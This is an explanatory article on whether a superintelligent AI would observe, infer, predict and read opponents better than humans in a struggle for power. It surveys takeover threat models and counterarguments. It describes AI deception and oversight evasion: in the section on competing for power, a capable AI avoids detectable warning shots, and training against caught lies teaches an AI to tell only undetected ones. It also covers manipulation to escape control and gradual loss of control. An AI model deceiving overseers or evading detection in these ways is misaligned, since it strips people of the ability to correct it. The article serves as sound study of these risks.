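# Would a superintelligent AI know and foresee more than the people it competed with for power?

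## What equal epistemic footing would mean

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have long worried that such a system might gain power against people's wishes. They disagree about how one-sided the struggle would be, and part of that disagreement is about knowledge. The people resisting the AI might see what was happening and predict what came next about as well as it did, or they might be far behind, like a chess beginner who misses a threat that a grandmaster sees. A party's epistemic footing is how well it can observe, infer, predict and read its opponent, compared with the other party.

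Whether an AI would seek power is a separate dispute. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised it to more than 10 percent. The philosopher Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to take precautions. The question of footing is who would know more during an attempt to gain power, assuming an AI made one.

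### Superintelligence and coming to power

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom expressly excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no single person can, but they are not intellects, and they perform worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation in real time. Because the definition compares an AI with individual brains, an AI could meet it and still know less chemistry than the world's chemists do between them. Some writers mean something stronger, an AI that outthinks human civilisation as a whole, though Carlsmith remarks that it isn't quite clear how to understand this, since civilisation's abilities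 change over time.

The definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Carlsmith warns against sliding from "better than human" to "arbitrarily capable", because real systems could fall anywhere in the wide range between the two. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that chess programs already beat every human at chess and nobody fears them for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, are concerned with broader systems that would also outperform people at research, persuasion and strategy. Carlsmith's argument requires less. He considers any AI that makes plans, understands what gaining power would bring it, and beats the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as hacking or military strategy.

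Coming to power means gaining enough control over resources, institutions or force that others can no longer easily overrule the party that has it. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to get things done, from power-over, the capacity to make others do what they otherwise would not. One party can gain power-to without anyone else losing. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, grows rich while her patients live longer. Coming to power always involves some power-over, because it leaves others less able to overrule the holder. Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss an AI could cause. It could control people's actions illegitimately (domination), take away their capacity to build a decent life (incapacitation), or leave them without influence over where civilisation goes (disenfranchisement). People would surely notice losing food and shelter, but they might not notice losing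 influence until long after it had happened, so knowledge matters most for disenfranchisement.

None of this requires a single AI in charge. Carlsmith observes that no one person or institution governs the world, but chimpanzees are still disempowered.

### The four abilities

Observing is gathering facts, whether through cameras, accounts, informants or stolen files. Inferring is working out from those facts something that nobody has directly seen. Predicting is saying what will happen, including what would happen under each option you have. Reading the opponent is working out what the other party knows, wants and is about to do. It is listed separately because an opponent, unlike the weather, can hide things, bluff, and change plans when they learn you have guessed them.

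Predicting is the easiest of the four to measure. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the standard method. The forecaster assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the score is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, a forecaster who gave 80 percent to what happened scores −0.32, one who gave 50 percent scores −1, and one who gave 5 percent scores −4.32. A perfect score is zero, and confident mistakes lower the score sharply. Averaged over enough questions, the score can be used to compare any two forecasters, human or machine. Reading an opponent can be scored the same way only if somebody writes down a guess at the opponent's next move beforehand, which people seldom do outside games and experiments.

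A competitor can be better at one of these abilities and worse at another. Suppose a hospital invites sealed bids to run its heating plant for five years, and the lowest price wins. The incumbent firm has run the plant for the last five years and holds the boiler's repair log, which the hospital has not published. The log is private information, meaning that one party to a contest has it and the other does not, and it gives the incumbent an advantage in observing. The challenger has only the published fuel bills, but it employs a better analyst. She sees that heat loss has been rising gradually from winter to winter and concludes that the boiler will fail within two years. The incumbent's engineers never reached that conclusion, even though they had the log. She also forecasts gas prices better than anyone at the incumbent does. But the incumbent's director used to work with the man who prices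 the challenger's bids, and knows that he adds 15 percent to his costs and trims the margin when he is afraid of losing.

So the incumbent leads in observing and in reading its opponent, and the challenger leads in inferring and predicting. Which firm is better informed overall depends on how much each lead matters, and that depends on events. If gas prices double, the forecast matters more than everything else combined, but if the bids land within one percent of each other, the director's memory of his colleague matters most. Equal footing between an AI and its human opponents would be similarly rough. Neither side's leads would clearly outweigh the other's, though the two sides need not match on all four abilities.

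How large a lead can grow depends on headroom, the distance between human performance at a task and the best performance possible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with games. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, since almost every child learns to force a draw. Chess has plenty, and machines have played it better than people since 1997. Pinball is hard for everybody but leaves little headroom in planning, because no intelligence could predict where the ball will go after a few bounces. A machine would have to win on reaction time or by keeping the ball out of the worst parts of the table. Pinball is a chaotic system, one in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Such systems have a prediction horizon, a time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple average of past outcomes. AI Impacts puts the horizon for weather at about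 ten days.

### Knowing more and having more

An epistemic advantage is a lead in one or more of the four abilities. It is easy to confuse with other leads that often accompany it. In the hospital example, the challenger might have a rich parent company that will accept two years of losses to get into the market. The challenger could then underbid anyone, so its victory would be no evidence of how good its analyst is.

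Carlsmith lists factors that the success of a power-seeking AI would depend on, including computing hardware, money, automated factories and weapons, human labour and hacking skill. An AI with a great deal of money has an advantage even if it knows little. Secrecy is also on the list, but it is an epistemic advantage because it depends on what the other party fails to observe. Epistemic and non-epistemic advantages also reinforce each other, since money buys sensors and data, and a good market forecast makes money. This makes it hard to tell afterwards which kind of advantage decided the outcome.

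Speed can be an advantage in both knowing and acting. Bostrom distinguishes several forms of superintelligence, including speed superintelligence, which the computer scientists Barak and Edelman compare to the clock speed of a processor in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person can draw far more inferences before a deadline, which is an epistemic advantage. Acting fast is a separate advantage that also requires machines, access and authority. Some steps can't be rushed, and Carlsmith notes that improving a system's capabilities can involve trial and error at the pace of the physical world.

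A decisive strategic advantage, also Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let one party dominate all others. Knowledge is only one of the things that may contribute to it. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed the United States just after the Second World War as a near example, since it had a few atomic bombs and could make more. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry, and that American bombers would first have had to get past its air defences. They disagreed over whether a handful of bombs and the aircraft to carry them would have been enough, though neither doubted that the Americans knew something the Soviets had not yet put to use. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds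 that such an advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today.

### Which opponent, and which contest

The easiest opponent for a superintelligence is a single expert. By Bostrom's definition, the AI would outthink the expert in nearly every case, but the expert could still have information the AI lacks. A doctor at the bedside, for example, can see things about the patient that are never recorded in the file. In forecasting, the strongest individual opponent is a superforecaster, a person whose forecasts of world events have been among the most accurate in repeated tournaments.

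Human institutions such as governments, companies, laboratories and armies together observe far more than any one person, and they can split a problem among thousands of specialists. Carlsmith argues that an AI could far outperform the best individual workers and still not beat the best human collectives with their technology. But institutions can't think together quickly. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same reading group, gives the example of the American retailer Target. A shop can respond to a theft as quickly as a person guarding a packet of chewing gum, but only because the company put someone there in advance and told them what to do. The organisation's intelligence went into those preparations, perhaps months or years earlier, rather than into the response itself.

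The opponent could also be people using AI, whom Barak and Edelman consider the relevant comparison. Bales allows that even AI systems less sophisticated than the hostile one might help people close the gap. A result against one kind of opponent does not carry over to the others. An AI that forecasts better than every superforecaster might not forecast better than a ministry whose analysts have their own AI systems.

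The kind of contest matters as much as the opponent. In a sudden seizure of power, over in hours or weeks, the AI's chances depend on what people fail to notice beforehand and how well it reads their first response. Ten-year forecasts help neither side. Institutions are weakest in this kind of contest because they can use only the plans they have already made.

In a rivalry that lasts years, institutions have time to pool what they know, catch their own mistakes and learn the other side's habits. Secrets also have time to leak. Long-range prediction would be very useful to whichever side could do it, but the prediction horizon limits both.

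A gradual handover may involve no conflict, because people pass decisions to AI systems one at a time, each time for good reasons. A hospital might let a program pick its heating contractor, later let it write the tender as well, and after some years employ nobody who could tell a good bid from a bad one. Bales describes this on a large scale, with AI systems spreading into so many activities that the world becomes too complex for people to understand or steer. He distinguishes this from takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. A handover doesn't require the AI to outguess anybody. The important question is whether people can still observe and understand their own situation well enough to know when to take a decision back.

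### Three positions

On one view, a superintelligence would know and foresee so much more than its human opponents that they could not effectively resist it. On a second view, people using AI would continue to know and foresee roughly as much as it did. On a third, better information does not by itself determine who wins.

The first two views contradict each other about the size of the gap. The third is an objection only to calling the gap "decisive", so a person could hold it and still think that a superintelligence would be far better informed.

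These views differ partly on matters of fact, including how much an AI could observe that people could not, how much people could hide from it, and how much prediction could improve, particularly over months and years. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) found that prediction has real limits but that AI could still improve substantially on human performance, which leaves the quantities open. The choice between the first and second views depends largely on how good the AI on the human side would be, whether people could trust what it told them, and which side would be better at reading the other. The third view depends more on history, particularly on how often the better-informed side has lost.

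## The case that a superintelligence would see and foresee far more than people

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect a superintelligence to know and foresee far more than people. Their view can be stated as an argument with four premises.

1. People perform far below the best possible level at observing, inferring, predicting and reading one another.
2. An AI could cover much of that distance, because it can run faster than a brain, hold more in memory, copy itself and spread over more hardware.
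3. The improvement would extend to strategy and to the understanding of people, as well as to mathematics and engineering.
4. A party so far ahead wins, because its opponents do not understand the contest they are in.

Chess shows what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by the last premise. An amateur who plays the best chess program knows he will lose, but he can't say which moves will beat him. If he could, he would play as well as the program. In their 2025 book, they expect people to lose to a superintelligence in the same way, through methods none of them foresaw. On this view, a critic who asks exactly how the AI would win, and gets no convincing answer, has learned little about whether it would. That also makes the premise hard to test, so the case depends heavily on the evidence for the other three.

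### Room above human ability

Carlsmith argues from the brain's physical limits that intelligence could go well beyond the human level. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, their signals travel at no more than some hundreds of metres per second, and the brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Computer chips cycle roughly ten million times faster than neurons fire, light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. These differences make it unlikely that human brains are close to the best that physics allows. The speed ratios only compare components, though, and one chip cycle accomplishes very little, so they don't imply that an AI would think ten million times faster than a person.

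*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by Kaj Sotala, makes a similar argument from biology. The width of the birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and larger brains use more energy and devote more of their volume to wiring. Sotala accepts that the benefits of extra intelligence probably shrink at some point, but he sees no reason why that point should match the level that human anatomy permits.

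He also looks for signs that the benefits of greater ability are already shrinking among very able people. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented Americans identified between 1972 and 1997. Within the top 1 percent of ability, 32 percent of the highest quarter earned doctorates, compared with 20 percent of the lowest quarter. Three percent of the highest quarter won tenure at a leading university, compared with 0.4 percent of the lowest. So more ability still helped, even near the top of the human range. But these career outcomes also depend on ambition and opportunity, and an academic post is weak evidence of the ability to foresee events.

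### How experts recognise a situation

Sotala uses research on human expertise to connect intelligence to prediction. He treats an expert as someone who can predict which actions will best serve a goal, and he divides that skill into pattern recognition and mental simulation.

His main example of recognition comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make decisions. A lieutenant took his crew into a one-storey house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was hotter than a small fire should have made it, and it was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about. According to Klein, years of fires had given the lieutenant a detailed expectation of what a kitchen fire is like, and this one didn't match it. A novice would have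 had to reason it through without knowing which details were important.

People acquire such expectations only where they get good feedback. In a 1992 review, the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the professions that perform well, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and court judges among those that perform badly. Weather forecasters face much the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new kind of case each time and may never find out.

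This research still seems compatible with a wide gap, although a struggle for power resembles intelligence analysis more than weather forecasting. Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman concluded that long-range political forecasts, like forecasts of individual share prices, offer almost no reliable cues to learn from. But they grouped warfare with poker, because good moves in both reliably improve a player's chances, even though luck can still decide the result.

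Sotala replies that the cues available in a field depend partly on who is looking. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory of the atmosphere, and he suspects that individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way. He notes that software using only a person's Facebook "likes" has produced personality profiles slightly more accurate than those written by the person's friends. A personality profile is still far from a prediction of what someone will do under pressure, but the result shows that data can contain usable signs that people overlook.

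### How experts simulate what comes next

When a situation is unfamiliar, experts imagine how it might develop. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, and he suspected that working memory sets the limit. Yet one professor used only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the end of socialism. Less skilled experts named only two factors and fell back on their ideology. The professor's main mistake was to believe the government's promise to close unproductive factories ruthlessly.

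An AI with a larger working memory could handle many more factors. It could also write down its model, find the missing factor (here, the government's caution), and add it before the next forecast. Computer models already track tens of thousands of variables, although Sotala expects that combining very different models in one simulation would take considerably more computing power.

He then asks how much prediction improves with better modelling, using superforecasters as evidence. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium, a radioactive poison. Flack first checked whether polonium could still be detectable after several years. Then he listed ways it might have got there, including poisoning by Israel or by a Palestinian enemy, and later contamination by someone who wanted to frame Israel, and he researched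 what each would have required. A person has to follow these branches one at a time without losing track of the whole, while an AI could assign a separate process to each branch and combine the results as they arrived.

Flack's tournament team, the Good Judgment Project, measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident mistakes. Always answering "fifty-fifty" scores 0.5. After the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the project's other forecasters 0.37. After the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They also predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so Sotala infers that they can't have considered vastly more factors than everyone else. If a slightly better model can let a forecaster predict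 three times as far ahead with the same accuracy, a much better one might extend that range a good deal further.

There is also a limit to how much a machine could improve on these scores. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster who always gave about 81 percent to the correct answer would score 0.07. Perfect foresight would improve on that by only 0.07, a little more than half the gap between the superforecasters and the others in the first year. The best people have therefore left only moderate room for improvement on the near-term public events that tournaments ask about. An AI could gain a wide lead only on questions that people answer badly, such as those about political events three to five years away, where Sotala notes that human accuracy falls towards chance. Tournament scores can't show whether an AI would do better on those questions or whether nobody could.

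Sotala acknowledges such limits, which come partly from chaos and partly from incomplete measurements. He thinks an AI couldn't make a single plan that covers every contingency. He expects it to act more like an expert in a complicated game, who can't calculate a win from the first move but handles each new position better than a novice. He also expects an AI to cope well after a surprise. Forecasters who can't foresee a terrorist attack can often predict how governments will respond to it. An AI that revised its plans faster and more accurately than its opponents could therefore have a large advantage in a long conflict, even if it couldn't see very far ahead.

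### Strategy and the reading of people

The argument so far would fit an AI that was excellent at forecasting but harmless in a negotiation. Bostrom's book addresses this with a list of "cognitive superpowers", skills that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's summary of the chapter, describes strategizing as the skill of achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. Social manipulation would help the AI escape human control, and intelligence amplification would let it make itself more intelligent. The list also includes hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

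Strategizing and social manipulation are the skills most directly relevant to whether a superintelligence would know and foresee more than people. Strategizing requires predicting the results of each option and guessing how an opponent will respond, and manipulation requires knowing what the other person wants, fears and already believes. Technology research and economic productivity mainly provide weapons and money.

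The AI wouldn't need to start with every skill on the list. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a system that was very good at AI research might use that ability to build the social skills it lacked. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has objected to claims of such fast growth, arguing that knowledge requires interaction with the world, which takes time. Sotala answers that a learner can get feedback from records. Chess players spend more time predicting the moves in grandmasters' published games than playing live opponents, and an AI could test its predictions about people against the many conversations, videos and forum posts online. He concedes that physics would probably need new experiments.

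Language models trained on such records have since shown how much a machine can learn about people from text. But the records contain no examples of people resisting a superintelligence, and people doing so would try to be unpredictable. An AI that had learned from old conversations would start with excellent general knowledge of human behaviour, but would still have to learn about its particular opponents during the contest. Yudkowsky expects that a sufficiently capable mind would need very little observation, an idea he dramatises in his story *That Alien Message*.

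*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's argument, contains the boldest version of the claim. It says that even a "seed" superintelligence, one at the start of its self-improvement, has "the cognitive and physical means to bring any resources on earth" under its control. Better foresight supports only the cognitive part of that premise, because the AI would also need physical means such as machines, money or human helpers, and would have to acquire them while people might be watching.

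### Competing with people for power

Carlsmith describes how an AI's lead in prediction could leave people with less evidence of danger. Early systems that seek power will probably do so clumsily. One might try to open a Bitcoin wallet, and the laboratory would notice and shut it down. Carlsmith calls such incidents warning shots because they show people that something is wrong. A more capable system can predict which attempts people would detect and avoid them. Visible incidents may then become rarer as the systems become more dangerous, and people could easily conclude that they had solved the problem.

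Training can make an AI's lies harder to catch. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn from the penalties which lies they miss, and tell only those. Carlsmith compares the developers to parents. Most parents can tell when a small child is lying, but that gives them little reason to think they could tell when a much cleverer adult is.

Carlsmith does not think such an AI's success is a foregone conclusion. The outcome depends on the opposition as well as the AI's abilities, and he expects people of that time to have better means of detection and defence than people have now. A system could be an extraordinary hacker by today's standards and still fail against the security of its own day. Factories and large research projects are also hard to hide. He thinks a lead in foresight would make an AI harder to catch and its plans harder to stop, but he leaves open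 whether that would be enough to win.

### Losing control to the better decision-maker

The same lead could also shift control to AI gradually. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" means existential risk), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes how. In this scenario, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand over most decisions where competence matters. The systems also take some decisions that nobody gave them, because their better judgement lets them manipulate situations. Once AI systems make most decisions, people no longer control the future, and the argument concludes that the future will then be bad by human standards.

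The AI Impacts page uses driving as its example. Once cars drive themselves better than people do, human drivers become a disadvantage and then become rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. AI Impacts adds that the AI's advantage might be better thinking, greater speed or lower cost. An AI could therefore replace people without knowing more than they do. If an AI approved loans as well as a bank's staff at a hundredth of the price, the bank would probably give it the work, even though it foresaw nothing the staff would have missed.

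AI Impacts's main counterargument is that people don't generally lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task. A driver who follows a navigation program at every junction still chooses the destination. This works as long as the owner can tell whether the software is pursuing the owner's goal. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, whom the page quotes, describes an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no adult friends to advise him. He can't tell a crook who interviews well from an honest manager, and references and trial periods don't help much. Even if he keeps the legal right to dismiss his manager, he doesn't know when to use it.

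People might hand over decisions to a superintelligent AI even if they knew about the danger. Carlsmith imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees much cleverer than humans that design vaccines and military strategies in return for food and entertainment. Many people would understand that the chimpanzees might seize power. But in a pandemic the pressure to use their vaccines would be intense, and a politician or general who refused their advice would lose to one who accepted it. In this scenario, people lose control because they compete with one another, and knowing the risk doesn't protect any of them individually.

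### The comparison with apes

The best-known support for the whole case is a comparison between species. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but people have cleverer brains, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. If machines became cleverer than people, the fate of people would depend on the machines. The comparison also fits the question of knowledge and foresight, because a gorilla can see loggers arrive but can't work out what a logging concession is or predict that a change in timber prices will bring more loggers.

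Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them, so a large lead in intelligence doesn't always give one species control over another. People also design and train their AI systems, whereas apes had no such influence over how humans evolved. Designers can test a system in thousands of situations before releasing it, and should learn something about how it will behave unless it recognises the tests.

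A deeper objection is that humans may owe their dominance more to shared culture than to individual intelligence. Carlsmith, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, notes that a single person without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People who lived 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they could not have decided the fate of every gorilla on earth. The difference is the knowledge and technology that each generation since has inherited and added to. If the objection is right, an AI cleverer than any single person would not have the advantage over humanity that humans have over apes.

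Defenders of the comparison can reply that AI systems would have a culture too, since they can read what people have written, form groups and invent technology. Carlsmith adds that copies of one system may be able to share information much more effectively than human groups can. A surgeon spends years teaching each apprentice, but once one copy of an AI has learned a skill, engineers can in principle transfer it to every other copy. In the first year of the forecasting tournament, teams beat individuals with similar training by 0.05 to 0.10 on the Brier score, which gives some idea of how much sharing helps. Sotala points out that the teams did this even though each member had to study much of the same material separately and could share it only as fast as people write and read.

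The reply shows that culture need not remain a human advantage, but it doesn't restore the comparison with apes. Part of a team's strength comes from members who think differently and catch one another's errors, and identical copies are likely to have the same blind spots. More importantly, the gorillas had no libraries, laboratories or intelligence services when humans arrived, whereas a superintelligence would face opponents who already pool the knowledge of billions of people, including much that nobody has written down. How much that knowledge would help them depends on how quickly they could search it and act on it compared with the AI.

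## The case that people using AI would stay roughly level

People could hand that searching to AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman based the second view on this possibility in 2022. They accept that a future AI may far outperform every living person in many fields, but they think it would have to outthink people and their software together, while most accounts of an AI takeover pit it against people alone. Chess players are barred from consulting a computer during a match, but people defending their power would use every program they had, including programs that write code, search for security holes and test plans.

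It might still do so if it planned far better than they did. Barak and Edelman argue that its lead in planning would be small, because better thinking helps less the further ahead a plan reaches.

### Why a lead might shrink with the horizon

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if it involves a limited stretch of time and someone can judge the result on its own merits. Winning a game of chess, writing a program to a specification and choosing shares to hold for a week are all short-term. Designing a bridge is also short-term, because engineers can test the design well before the bridge opens. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over the next decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has tried it. Gaining power over the world is a long-term goal, and might involve founding companies, winning elections in several countries and building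 laboratories in secret.

Forecasts usually get worse as they approach the prediction horizon. Suppose a simple rule, such as always giving the long-run average, has an average error of 10 points, and an AI's error is 2 points for next week, 6 for next year and 9.5 for ten years ahead. The error of people who know only the rule is then 8 points larger than the AI's for next week, 4 for next year and half a point for ten years ahead. Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to have a horizon, as the weather does, because so many people, each hard to predict, respond to one another. But they sketch how error grows with time without measuring it, so they don't establish how many months or years ahead the AI's lead would disappear in politics or war.

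AI Impacts replies that more intelligence still helps, even where the returns are lower. In the example above, people already know the best simple rule, but in a complicated system it can take a lot of intelligence to find good rules of thumb and to know when to apply them. People are also bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. AI Impacts therefore accepts that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero. It also doubts that people with narrow AI (programs built for particular tasks) could compete with a superintelligence.

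A small lead is worth less in a struggle for power than in a long series of bets. A gambler who wins 51 percent of even-money bets has about a 98 percent chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. A struggle for power involves far fewer separate decisions, and one bad loss can end it.

A reader who commented on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that an AI needs only one long-range plan that people can't match, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. The objection is logically fair, but the AI would also have to know in advance which of its plans would work, which is another long-range prediction.

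### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman illustrate their argument with two competing firms. One has a human chief executive who employs AI engineers and AI advisers. AI runs the other entirely.

An AI adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and may recommend one, but a person decides. The adviser also has to explain how its recommendation would improve something the firm can measure. It might propose selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The chief executive can understand that reasoning, check market share after a few months and stop if it hasn't risen.

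An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy rather than one decision. The individual steps might show no measurable progress, and the strategy might pay off only if the firm followed it to the end. Barak and Edelman compare it to a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has an answer to every reply. If each side has about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 729 million possible sequences after each side has moved three times. There may be no shorter way to explain the sacrifice than to go through those sequences, and a board given a strategy like that would have to trust the AI blindly.

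They doubt that strategies like this work outside games. A plan that depends on ten guesses in a row, each 80 percent likely to be right, succeeds about 11 percent of the time. The arithmetic also partly supports the other side, since the plan would succeed about 35 percent of the time if each guess were 90 percent likely to be right. Barak and Edelman would answer that the AI's guesses about the later steps would be hardly better than anyone else's.

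They also consider an AI chief executive with superhuman intuition, which makes excellent long-range decisions but can't explain them. They can't rule this out, but in 2022 they saw no evidence for it in machine learning's successes. They add that a great executive's gut feeling is often about which measure to put first, such as market share over short-term profit. A human chief executive could adopt that kind of priority on an adviser's recommendation.

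The example fits a company better than a seizure of power. An AI chief executive has to win the trust of a cautious board, which is one reason Barak and Edelman expect firms to prefer advisers. An AI acting for itself has no board to persuade, so it could follow a strategy that nobody else understood. The only remaining obstacle would be the difficulty of predicting the world.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

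Barak and Edelman argue that long-range decisions depend less on intelligence. As evidence, they use data from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, who matched young men's scores on the Swedish army's cognitive tests with the men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
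| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |

The heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. They allow that firms might do better with smarter chief executives, but think companies that pay so much would already have hired them.

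AI Impacts offers another explanation. If a chief executive also needs charisma, and few exceptionally intelligent candidates have it, a board will often choose someone less clever but more charismatic. Extra intelligence could still improve that person's decisions, but the averages can't show by how much because they only reflect who gets the job.

The table also contains a trend in the opposite direction. Among heads of firms, the average score rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, which presumably involve the most people and the longest plans. Admission rules may also explain the doctors' lead, since medical schools select by academic results and nobody has to pass an examination to run a company.

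The scale is also a problem, because the army marked the tests from 1 to 9, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. An average three standard deviations above the mean would be 11, which no group could reach. The scores show that most leaders are not at the top of the range. But the best and worst groups in the table differ by less than one standard deviation, and a superintelligence would be far outside the human range. On balance, the Swedish data add very little to the argument about AI.

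### People acting with AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on test scores. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they say there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have gained nearly all of theirs through tools. They see AI as another such tool, so they think improving it can also increase what people are able to do.

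The essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats chess as an exception, because it rewards fast calculation in long sequences and a human partner can hardly do better than accept the program's move. Most work doesn't depend on that kind of speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. In a slide talk of the same name, based on the essay, Narayanan divides the limits on human ability into computational limits (as in chess), intrinsic limits (as in writing) and limits of knowledge (as in medical research). Faster calculation can't supply the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

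In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could prove this view wrong if they fail. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams with simple automated tools. The second is that the same will be true of persuading people to act against their own interests. They think human performance in both areas is already close to the irreducible error, the error that remains however good the forecaster or persuader is, because the events are partly random.

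The words "against their own interests" exclude much of the evidence on persuasion. In one test that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, a language model tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity willingly, so success in that test is weak evidence that an AI could persuade a guard to open a door. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions aren't fully precise, because they don't know how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as impatience or poorly judged probabilities.

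The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so human ability is unlikely to be near the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that forecasting takes fairly little calculation, so a trained team with simple tools can extract almost everything the data contain. The limit they mean is set by the data, not by human biology. Error that is irreducible with current data can fall when better data arrive. Better opinion polls, for example, would improve everyone's election forecasts. Research done with AI might also improve the training of human forecasters.

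This answer makes the view more plausible but harder to test. If an AI pulled ahead, a defender could say that people hadn't yet learned to use the new tools. But the original prediction refers to simple tools, so a team that matched the best AI available by copying its forecasts wouldn't confirm anything about trained people.

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander's summer 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, treats Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting as a good test case. He judged the best programs and the best people too close to tell apart at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if people are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. But a steadily improving program would also tie with people as it passed the human level, so scores from the next year or two will be more informative.

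Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the scope of their view. They leave out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and dynamics of its own, although force is one of the main ways to gain power. They also say they don't know what would follow the AI they describe, which is advanced but not superintelligent. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by AI systems that improve themselves. Anyone who expects superintelligence to arise through such a discontinuity could accept the framework for now and still expect people to fall behind later.

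### What people add to a team

In "advanced chess" tournaments in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman found no major tournament of this kind since AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that mastered chess in 2017 by playing against itself. They presume that chess programs became so strong that they no longer needed human partners.

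The chess teams therefore kept their edge only while the person had knowledge the program lacked. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, found a similar pattern across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was more accurate. Combining people and AI hurt results most on decisions and worked better for creating things such as text or images. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, before today's systems, and most involved one person making quick judgements rather than an institution planning for months.

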